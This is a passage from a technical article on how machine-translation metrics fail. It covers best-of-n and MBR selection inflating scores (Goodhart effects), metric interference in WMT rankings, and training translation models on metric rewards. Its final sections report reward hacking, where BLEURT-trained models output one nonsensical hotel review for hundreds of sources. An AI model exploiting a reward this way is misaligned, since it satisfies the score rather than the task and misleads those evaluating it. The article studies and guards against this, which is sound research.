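SENTINEL-SRC scored 76% in Arabic without seeing the translations, which makes the other Arabic scores less impressive. MetricX-25 scored only one point higher, even though its input names the dialect. In Serbian, the prompted judges did much better than the fitted metrics but still well behind the second rater. They matched or beat the second rater in Icelandic, where translations in the wrong language were not the main problem.

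Many metrics use multilingual encoders, which give similar vectors to equivalent sentences in different languages. This may contribute to the weakness, because a metric could then penalize a translation in the wrong language too little. Amrhein and colleagues recommended that developers model individual languages explicitly rather than rely on these shared vectors alone.

Another 2025 challenge set, MSLC25, included empty sources and translations, and some metrics again gave unexpected scores. A program can easily detect an empty translation before calling the metric, so this failure is less worrying than the others if developers remember to check.

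Even when a translation is in the right language, metrics are less reliable for languages with few human ratings. The SSA-MTE challenge set contains about 12,800 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics' rank correlation with these ratings was below 0.4, and the results varied widely between languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, is more favourable overall, reporting that automatic scores matched human judgement "rather well" in its side-by-side analysis. That analysis used only part of one round of ratings, and it also found errors that the metrics repeatedly missed.

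### Tone, stories and poor references

The metrics in *Omnilingual MT* had trouble with register, coherence between sentences, and the importance of particular words. For example, one sentence made sense only if the reader knew from context that it was about a purse. The translation deserved a score of 2 under the project's guidelines, meaning crucial information was missing or wrong, but the metrics did not penalise it accordingly.

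These weaknesses matter especially in literary translation. "Möchten Sie sich setzen?" and "Willst du dich setzen?" can both translate "Would you like to sit down?", but the first is formal and the second familiar. In a novel, the wrong one can change the relationship between two characters. A metric that scores each sentence separately has no information about that relationship.

There is less direct evidence on literature. WMT's 2025 texts included short stories, but its main metric results combine them with news, speech and social media. Metrics also tend to undervalue the more varied wording of human translations, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training mainly on machine output. They would probably undervalue free literary translations more than technical ones for this reason.

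A reference can give a metric useful information, but it can also mislead the metric. If the reference for the bakery notice mistakenly has "ten", a string metric will reward a system that makes the same mistake. String metrics' system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower where WMT's 2025 references were poor, which is consistent with this, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop the references caused. Several judges that used no reference did 0.11 to 0.20 better in the language pairs with poor references than in those with good ones, which suggests that the pairs differed in other ways too. The pairs with poor references were English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, whereas the group with good references included Icelandic and Estonian, for which smaller language models have less training text.

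### Recognising a translation without errors

As translation systems improve, metrics more often have to compare good translations. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested how well metrics do this, using WMT's 2023 English–German MQM ratings. The table gives rank correlations with the human scores, and its last column includes only translations without major errors.

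| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23, no reference | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

Part of the drop is unavoidable, since good translations differ little and many have the same human score. But a developer with a strong system has to choose between good translations, and COMET's lead over BLEU was small on these.

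Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether metrics gave a nearly perfect score, at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, to translations in which the specialists had found no errors. Nine of the 15 metrics did not. "On Mondays the bakery doesn't open until nine" and "the bakery opens at nine on Mondays, not before" should both get a perfect score, but a metric fitted to DA scores may never give one to any translation. A lower cut-off would easily correct for low scores alone, but the scores for error-free translations also varied a great deal, so any cut-off will reject some good translations or accept some bad ones.

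GEMBA-MQM was best at recognising error-free translations. However, it uses GPT-4, and it often found no errors in GPT-4 translations in which people had marked some. A prompted judge may therefore be a poor choice for comparing the model it runs on with a competitor. In 2025, programs that mark individual errors still fell well short of human annotators, even though most were built on newer language models.

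### Why fitting ratings leads to these errors

When a network trained to minimise squared error can't detect whether a passage contains errors, its best prediction is the average score of similar passages in the training data. If most long passages in that data had errors, a flawless long passage will get too low a score.

Minimising squared error also gives rare errors little influence. Suppose that one training sentence in 200 contains a wrong number, which costs 5 points, and that the raters' noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise contributes 2² = 4 to the average squared error. Failing to detect wrong numbers adds only

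1/200 × 199/200 × 5² ≈ 0.12.

If penalties also vary with length by a standard deviation of just 1 point, using length reduces the squared error by 1, about eight times as much as checking numbers does. Training therefore favours using length much more strongly, even though length only accompanied lower scores in the training data and doesn't cause bad translation. As a result, a metric can fit the ratings of past systems well and still fail on texts where the patterns in those ratings don't hold.

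The biomedical experiment supports this explanation. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 medical ratings to COMET's training data, its correlation with raters on medical text rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. The network stayed the same size, so it already had the capacity to score medical translations better and needed suitable ratings to learn from. Training the underlying language model on more medical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, which also suggests that the ratings were the limiting factor.

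Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of length on MetricX-24 and showed that its training data had few long, error-free examples. They retrained the metric to predict errors per unit of length, which vary much less with length than total errors do. This reduced the penalty for texts of more than three segments, and agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the original metric's.

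They also compared three sizes of MetricX-24 and found no sign that larger networks were less biased. On translations from English, the smallest favoured the shorter paraphrase 51.6% of the time and the largest 54.7%. This is limited evidence, because the comparison used the paraphrase test while the retraining experiment addressed the penalty for additional content, and the two biases may have different causes.

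Skewed ratings don't fully explain why longer texts score lower, because prompted judges also lowered those scores, and several of them had not been fitted to ratings. The cause may simply be that these judges list errors and add up the penalties. If a judge wrongly marks a minor error in every second segment, a flawless text will lose 8 points as it grows from one segment to five.

Some errors may come from the language model's original training text. The GAMBIT+ challenge set pairs translations that differ only in a worker's gender where the source doesn't specify it, such as "el enfermero" and "la enfermera" for "the nurse". All the metrics in the analysis scored the two versions differently on average. Most favoured the masculine version overall, but often favoured the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. The University of Amsterdam's probability-based metric had one of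 the largest gaps, even though it uses no human ratings.

COMET's weak response to wrong numbers was also hard to fix with more data. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to its training data, roughly a tenth of the total, and lowered the human scores for these examples by up to 0.8 standard deviations. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of change, but a single wrong digit still lowered its score much less than a damaged noun did. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained encoder represents different numbers too similarly for the extra training to separate them. The retrained versions agreed with WMT's raters about as well as the original, with system-level correlations that differed by no more than 0.006 on average. A developer who compared the metrics only by their agreement with raters would have had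 almost no reason to choose the one that was better at detecting wrong numbers.

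## Choosing translations by their score

A metric that barely penalises a wrong year does little harm as long as wrong years are rare. It does more harm when a program generates a hundred translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favours translations the metric overrates. The gap between score and quality widens even though no model has been trained on the metric and only the choice among candidates has changed.

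### Best-of-n and MBR decoding

Translation models often produce a single output by greedy decoding, which adds the most probable next word at each step. To get a choice of outputs, a program can instead draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that each run gives a different translation. A new text has no reference, so best-of-n needs a metric M that works without one:

choice = the yᵢ with the highest M(source, yᵢ).

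Translation researchers call this reference-free reranking or QE decoding.

With a reference-based metric, a program can use MBR decoding, in which the candidates themselves stand in for the missing reference:

score(yᵢ) = (1/n) × Σⱼ M(yᵢ, yⱼ).

If 90 of 100 translations of the bakery notice say that the oven is being serviced, a candidate that says the oven is waiting will resemble few of the others and get a low score. But if most of the translations make this mistake, MBR decoding favours it. The method is also slow, since 128 candidates need 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons, while best-of-n needs only 128 scores.

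### How much of the winning score is luck

Suppose that, for candidates from one source,

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent, normally distributed and measured from their averages. A candidate with score s then has an expected quality of

s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is var(quality), and the variance of the score is var(quality) + var(error).

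If both variances are 1, the fraction is a half. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates therefore has an average score of about 2.5 and an average quality of about 1.25. A random candidate averages 0 on both, so choosing by score does improve quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. A developer who compares this system with an otherwise identical one that doesn't choose among candidates will measure an average lead of about 2.5, when the real lead is about 1.25.

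The fraction is also the square of the correlation between score and quality, so it shrinks faster than the correlation as the candidates become more similar in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the fraction is 0.06, and the highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores 1.8 above average but is only 0.11 above average in quality. Strong translation systems may well produce candidates this similar in quality, because most of them are already good.

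In this model, adding candidates always helps, but by less and less. That changes if the metric gives high scores to translations with a rare flaw. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has such a flaw, with a quality of −5, worse than almost any other, but a score of 6, higher than almost any other. These candidates reduce the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a test on 300 translations would probably include none of them. The table shows how often they appear in larger sets and how they affect the winner's quality.

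| Candidates | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's quality, no flaw | Sets with a flawed candidate | Winner's quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 12% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |

With 1,000 candidates, the flaw makes the average winner much worse than a translation picked at random, although its score is higher than ever.

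In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named both effects as variants of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the first, *regressional Goodhart*, a high score is partly luck and the quality behind it is closer to average. In the second, *extremal Goodhart*, the relation between score and quality that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down among the highest scores. A developer facing only the regressional kind can discount the score and still choose the top candidate, but the extremal kind requires limiting the number of candidates or checking the winner some other way.

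### Other metrics inflate too

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the inflation on real translations. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 candidate translations per segment in 14 language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues used one metric at a time to choose among the candidates, then scored the chosen translations with all the metrics. Some of their results are below. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

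| How the translation was chosen | MetricX-23 | xCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no choice | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| Best of 128 with reference-free MetricX | 0.90 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 17.6 |

Every metric gave its best score to the translations chosen with that same metric. For reference-free metrics, this is true by definition. The result is less obvious for reference-based metrics, because MBR decoding compares candidates with each other, while the final score compares the chosen translation with a human reference.

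Developers often try to avoid this problem by choosing with one metric and evaluating with another. In this experiment, though, choosing with MetricX also raised the xCOMET score, and choosing with xCOMET improved the MetricX score. The simple model shows why that isn't independent confirmation. Suppose a second metric also has an error variance of 1, and its errors have a correlation of ρ with those of the first. Its expected score for the best of 16 is

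1.25 + ρ × 1.25.

The second metric would show the true gain of 1.25 if its errors were independent of the first metric's, but with an error correlation ρ of 0.6 it shows 2.0, which includes more than half of the false gain. Learned metrics have often been trained on the same WMT ratings, so they are likely to share errors.

When Kovacs and colleagues chose translations with BLEURT, overlap with the references fell sharply, from 26.4 to 21.0 BLEU points. This doesn't show that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises good paraphrases. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier experiments with MBR decoding, including work by Freitag and others in 2022 that used BLEURT, raters preferred the chosen translations to greedy ones.

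### What the raters found

Kovacs and colleagues then had people rate the translations using MQM. The test covered six language pairs with 400 source segments each, and one rater scored every version of a given segment. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
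|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Best of 128 with reference-free MetricX | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Both MetricX versions in turn | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of different metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

Choosing translations with a single metric did not improve quality overall. Best-of-n with the reference-free MetricX was significantly worse than greedy decoding, even though xCOMET and CometKiwi both scored its output higher. Choosing with MetricX reduced style and terminology errors but increased meaning errors by more.

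One Chinese source sentence shows how this can happen. Someone phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet", which isn't in the source. MetricX gave this translation a penalty of 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the correct greedy translation. The human rater gave it 11 penalty points and the greedy translation 1. Kovacs and colleagues point out that in MBR decoding, MetricX compares each candidate only with the other candidates, not with the source. A fluent translation can therefore be chosen even if it adds something false, as long as many candidates add the same thing.

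They attribute the contrast with earlier studies to improvements in translation models. Older models made many fluency errors, and choosing translations by metric score was good at removing them. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, so there was less to gain and the metric's errors mattered more. This fits the formula, where the share of real gain falls as the candidates become more alike. Greedy decoding is also a harder baseline than the average candidate in the model. Random sampling probably produces worse translations on average, so choosing among the samples has to make up that difference before it can improve on greedy decoding.

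The ensemble did much better. For each segment, the program ranked the 128 candidates by every metric and kept the one with the best average rank. In the shipping example, it chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon." CometKiwi-23-XXL and COMET-22, two metrics from the same broad family as xCOMET, had scored the translation with the invented stock shortage lower than the greedy translation, so different learned metrics don't always share a mistake.

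Averaging metrics helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the model with 16 candidates, averaging four metrics with independent errors raises the winner's quality from 1.25 to 1.58, but only to 1.35 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The human ratings show a similar pattern. Filtering with the reference-free MetricX and then choosing with its reference-based version gave a penalty of 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. The successful ensemble used several families of metrics, though leaving out string metrics such as BLEU made almost no difference (a penalty of 1.28).

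An ensemble takes a lot of compute because it repeats all those comparisons for every reference-based metric. Kovacs and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute. It first used reference-free metrics to reduce the 128 candidates to 32, then applied MBR decoding with several learned metrics. Its penalty was also 1.27.

These results come from one translation model and one rater per translation, so the exact differences are uncertain. xCOMET, CometKiwi and COMET-22 were each used alone to choose translations in only two of the six language pairs. For English–German, translations chosen with CometKiwi were significantly worse than those from greedy decoding (2.96 against 2.22). Those chosen with COMET-22 were slightly better (2.07), but that difference could be due to chance. Choosing by one metric can still work, but a developer can't use other learned metrics to tell whether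 it has.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call the problem *metric interference*. It occurs when someone evaluates an output with a metric that influenced it, or with a related metric. The influence is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it affects the model itself, for example when it is used to select training data.

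One study compared using a metric indirectly, to select training data, with using it directly, to choose among a model's translations. For the indirect case, it fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a metric. Filtering with CometKiwi raised the model's English–Chinese score from 67.8 to 73.0 on CometKiwi and from 21.7 to 26.2 on BLEU. Other metrics improved too, so much of the gain was probably real. For the direct case, the study used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding over 20 candidates. Choosing with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4, but the score on chrF, a string metric, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

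The distortion is clearer in individual translations. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, without using a metric to choose translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they applied MBR decoding with COMET, about a third of the translations gained on COMET and lost on chrF. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. In WMT's 2025 data, raters usually confirmed average gains of about that size, but such a gain is weak evidence of improvement once COMET has chosen the translations.

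The same distortion appeared when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024. Using prompted language models to choose translations was no safer. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model built to judge text, for Chinese–English MBR decoding, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET and chrF scores both fell.

### Unbabel's Tower at WMT 2024

WMT's public rankings contain two large examples of metric interference. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the winners of the human evaluation in eight pairs, counting statistical ties and ignoring the human reference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine.

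By average human score, Tower was the best machine system only for English–Czech. It came second for English–Hindi, English–Ukrainian and English–Chinese, and third for Czech–Ukrainian, English–Icelandic and English–Russian. It came fifth for English–Spanish, with 88.9 points out of 100 compared with 93.4 for the highest-rated system, Dubformer, and sixth for English–Japanese. Tower was very good, but the automatic ranking exaggerated its advantage over other systems.

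The organisers suggest that the likely cause was their use of "the same metric (COMET)" that Tower used in MBR decoding. That is a little too simple. Their ranking combined MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL, chosen because they use different pretrained models. Tower chose its translations with COMET, according to Pombal and colleagues at Unbabel. CometKiwi belongs to the same family but is a different metric and doesn't use a reference.

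Scoring the translations with a related metric would be enough to explain the result. When Kovacs and colleagues chose Gemini's translations with COMET-22, the score on a 2023 version of CometKiwi rose from 68.2 to 70.0, and the MetricX-23 penalty fell from 1.58 to 1.40. People rated those choices in two language pairs, and their ratings showed no significant improvement over greedy decoding. Combining two metrics from different families therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Pombal and colleagues also cite the work on Tower as an example of filtering training data with metrics, so MBR decoding may not be the only thing inflating the scores.

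They used this case to test a correction, MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET would have scored if it had not chosen the translations. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use a metric to choose, such as Tower with greedy decoding, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
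3. Score the suspect translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score instead of the real one.

If COMET rises without a matching rise in the other metrics, the prediction leaves out most of that rise. The method needs no human ratings, but it can't remove an error that all the metrics share, and the other metrics may be inflated too, as they were in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment.

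The measured benefit was small. Over all pairs of systems that included Tower, MintAdjust had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. When the comparison was limited to Tower and three strong language models, MintAdjust had 0.685 and COMET 0.678. Fitting the correction on all the other systems and using only reference-based metrics raised the overall figure to 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same test data. COMET did about as well as MetricX and xCOMET in these comparisons, which is more evidence that switching to another learned metric solves little.

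### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT 2025

For 2025, the organisers expanded the automatic ranking to five scorers. Kocmi and colleagues list three learned metrics (MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL) and two language models prompted with GEMBA (GPT-4.1 and Command A). For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the ranking used only the string metric chrF++, because nobody had established that the other scorers worked for those languages.

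Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, came first in every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. The table shows the human scores for Shy and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall with human raters. Rankings exclude the human reference translation. Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean have MQM scores, where closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | Shy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy's position with raters |
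|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 3 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 | 94.2 | 3 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4 |
| Japanese–Chinese | −6.1 | −4.4 | 4 |
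| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 | 9.8 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | joint 12 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 18 (last) |

Shy was still impressive for its size. It was the best entry in 10 language pairs among open systems of up to 20 billion parameters. But raters typically ranked it fourth, and it trailed Gemini by 14 points in Icelandic.

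Its developers had optimised it for scores of much the same kind as those in the ranking. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the formula:

reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek.

They first used this reward to train the translation model by reinforcement learning. The model then generated five candidates per source, with different amounts of randomness, and a second model, trained on the same reward, either selected one or combined them into a new translation.

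The reward and the ranking used similar but not identical scorers. Kocmi and colleagues identify the metric in the reward as xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the xCOMET-XL in the ranking. The reward also used DeepSeek-V3 with a GEMBA prompt, whereas the ranking used that kind of prompt with GPT-4.1 and Command A. Zheng and colleagues don't list MetricX or CometKiwi in their reward. They used the reward both in training and to choose the final translations, so we can't tell from the human results how much each use contributed to the inflation.

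The English–Czech scores show where the system's lead came from. They come from the organisers' preliminary ranking, with the human scores added. Higher is better in every column.

| System | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | −5.5 | 0.658 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | −6.2 | 0.633 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
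| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 0.630 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | −6.5 | 0.628 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | −6.5 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

All three fitted metrics ranked Shy first, including the two that weren't in its reward, while both language models ranked Gemini and GPT-4.1 above it. The ranking rescaled all five sets of scores and averaged them with equal weight, so the three fitted metrics outweighed the two language models. Kocmi and colleagues had warned in the preliminary ranking that scores from different learned metrics are often correlated. The language models weren't neutral either, since GPT-4.1 scored its own translations and both models rated those translations too highly relative to DeepSeek's.

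Laniqo is a more extreme case. Its developers used MBR decoding and quality estimation to choose translations, and it had the second-highest xCOMET score for English–Czech, but raters placed it 17th of 19 machine systems. Both language-model judges also gave it low scores, so those scores would have been a useful warning in this case.

Optimisation doesn't explain all of Shy's bad results. In Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, some systems with no known tuning on metrics also scored close to zero with raters. Shy's xCOMET score there was 0.388 and GPT-4.1's was 0.265, but raters gave Shy 3.2 and GPT-4.1 77.0. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, which wasn't in Shy's reward, and even the best human score was below 10.

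Systems that choose translations by a metric don't always do worse in human rankings than in automatic ones. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, a system that combined MBR decoding with word alignment, which matches words in the translation to words in the source. Raters put it first for English–Chinese, ahead of Shy and of three systems that had beaten or nearly matched it in automatic scores: Wenyiil, Gemini and GPT-4.1. Word alignment may have helped by penalising candidates that drifted from the source, though one system isn't enough evidence to establish that.

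The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* nevertheless reported that Tencent's models had taken first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, which matches the automatic ranking, not the human one. In the 15 language pairs without a human evaluation, Shy's first places in the automatic ranking remain the official result.

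## Training a translation system on a metric's score

Shy-hunyuan-MT's human scores reflect both training on a metric and using it to choose translations, but other teams have tested training separately. In the tests that used human raters, they judged the trained model about as good as the one it started from, or better, but the metric poorly predicted the size of the improvement. In a few runs that people did not rate, the metric's score rose even though the model stopped translating altogether.

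Ordinary training uses texts that people have already translated. A program adjusts the model so that it gives the human translation a higher probability. The model gets no feedback on its own outputs, so it doesn't learn that "the oven is being repaired" is a much better miss than "the oven is waiting". Training on a score supplies this feedback, because the program adjusts the model to increase

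expected reward = Σ P(y | source) × r(y),

where P(y | source) is the probability that the model produces the translation y, and r(y) is the score of that translation. The sum covers every possible translation, so in practice the program estimates it from a handful of outputs.

### BLEU as the reward

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale attempt. The Google team trained a neural model in the ordinary way on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, then refined it using a metric's score as the reward. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU. It counts all runs of one to four words, then computes the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output. The score is the smaller share, so an output can't do well by being very short or very long. The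 team also kept a little of the ordinary training objective, which made the refinement more stable.

Raters fluent in both languages then scored four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each of the two neural entries in the table combines eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, ordinary training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
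| Neural system, refined on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

The refinement raised BLEU by 0.81 points and left the human score essentially unchanged. The team offered three possible reasons: they had rated few sentences, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what raters value.

The BLEU gain of 0.81 points was small, well below the roughly 3 points at which raters usually confirmed a difference in WMT's 2025 data. However, moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would raise the human score by about 0.14, which 500 sentences might have been enough to detect. The rate may not apply here, though, because BLEU is unreliable for comparing systems built in different ways. The experiment makes a large improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

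On English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 points on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. The team left this refinement out of their experiments on Google's production data because they weren't sure it improved anything except BLEU.

### BLEURT as the reward

If BLEU was the problem, a metric fitted to human ratings should make a better reward. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tested this with BLEURT on translation into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. For each source, the model produced ten candidates and BLEURT picked out the best and the worst. Training then reduced

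loss = max(0, α × (BLEURT(best) − BLEURT(worst)) − s(best) + s(worst)),

where s is the model's own score for a candidate, and α is a constant. The loss reaches zero once the model prefers the best candidate by a wide enough margin. The required margin grows with the gap in BLEURT, so near-ties have little influence.

For comparison, Shu and colleagues trained other models in the same way on a sentence-level version of BLEU. Each cell gives the BLEU score, then the BLEURT score.

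| Translation from | Ordinary training | Trained on BLEU | Trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 / 0.167 | 31.0 / 0.164 | 28.9 / 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.1 / 0.069 | 34.5 / 0.071 | 34.2 / 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.2 / 0.086 | 35.1 / 0.094 | 33.1 / 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.8 / 0.154 | 28.9 / 0.174 | 20.8 / 0.202 |

BLEURT proved much easier to raise than BLEU. For Japanese, it rose by nearly a third while BLEU fell by 8 points.

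Crowd workers then compared pairs of models on German, Russian and Japanese, with 50 sentences per language and three workers per sentence. The table shows how often the majority preferred the first or the second model. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Meaning | Fluency | Nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against ordinary | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| BLEU-trained against ordinary | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |
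| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% / 23% | 23% / 23% | 25% / 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT made translations more complete and tended to improve their meaning, but the evidence is thin. On 150 sentences, 23% against 17% is about 35 wins against 26 losses, a difference that could easily be chance. The BLEU-trained model had a clearer advantage over ordinary training than the BLEURT-trained one did. The workers judged the translations mainly against a reference, which may have favoured wording close to it and so helped the BLEU-trained model.

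The ratings are better evidence that the training did no obvious damage. Even for Japanese, where BLEU had collapsed, the workers preferred the meaning of the BLEURT-trained translations 26% of the time and that of the ordinary ones 29%. Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 of them better than before, ten about the same and five worse. So a large drop in BLEU doesn't by itself show that a model has begun to exploit its reward.

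One warning sign was that changing a single rare surname in a translation could shift the BLEURT score a lot, even when both versions had the name wrong.

### A hotel review for every source

Two years later, BLEURT failed badly as a reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on each of six metrics to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They used minimum risk training, which takes a set of candidate translations (here 12) and shifts probability towards those that the metric scores highly.

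Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero. The model gave the same translation for 689 of the 3,003 different sentences in the test set, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386.

The text is a clumsy hotel review. It begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("location of the hotel was basically excellent"), praises the staff, then repeats both points, and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

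The researchers think two things were needed. The English–German training texts contain many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce one. BLEURT also had to overrate it, perhaps because its own training data was skewed in a similar way. They didn't test this by removing the reviews and retraining. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a different weakness. A German–English model trained on its score translated hundreds of sources as "Mallorca!" over and over.

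Shu and colleagues did not see this problem, perhaps because all their models translated into English. Yan and colleagues also found that training on BLEURT was stable for translation into English, with COMET usually rising alongside it, but they ran into trouble with translation out of English. BLEURT peaked within 550 training steps in all three directions into English, but kept rising for 5,750 steps in English–German. The teams also used different versions of BLEURT, the original English-only one in 2021 and a multilingual one in 2023, so direction may not be the whole explanation.

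COMET was more robust. An English–German model trained on it gained 13% on COMET and 2% on BLEURT, but lost 15% on BLEU. This doesn't prove that COMET is safe, because Yan and colleagues found flaws by looking for disagreement between metrics, which, as they point out, can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share. They had no human ratings, though the hotel review is clearly a bad translation.

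Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to mix in ordinary training:

loss = λ × (loss from the metric) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss),

with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, since a text that fools BLEURT is unlikely to fool both. Yan and colleagues checked the variety of the outputs by computing their entropy. The references had 11.55 bits, which is the value for 3,003 sentences that all differ. The model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, as if it were choosing among only about 96 sentences. Both combinations brought the figure back to 11.55.

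### Grow and Improve: the ReST experiment

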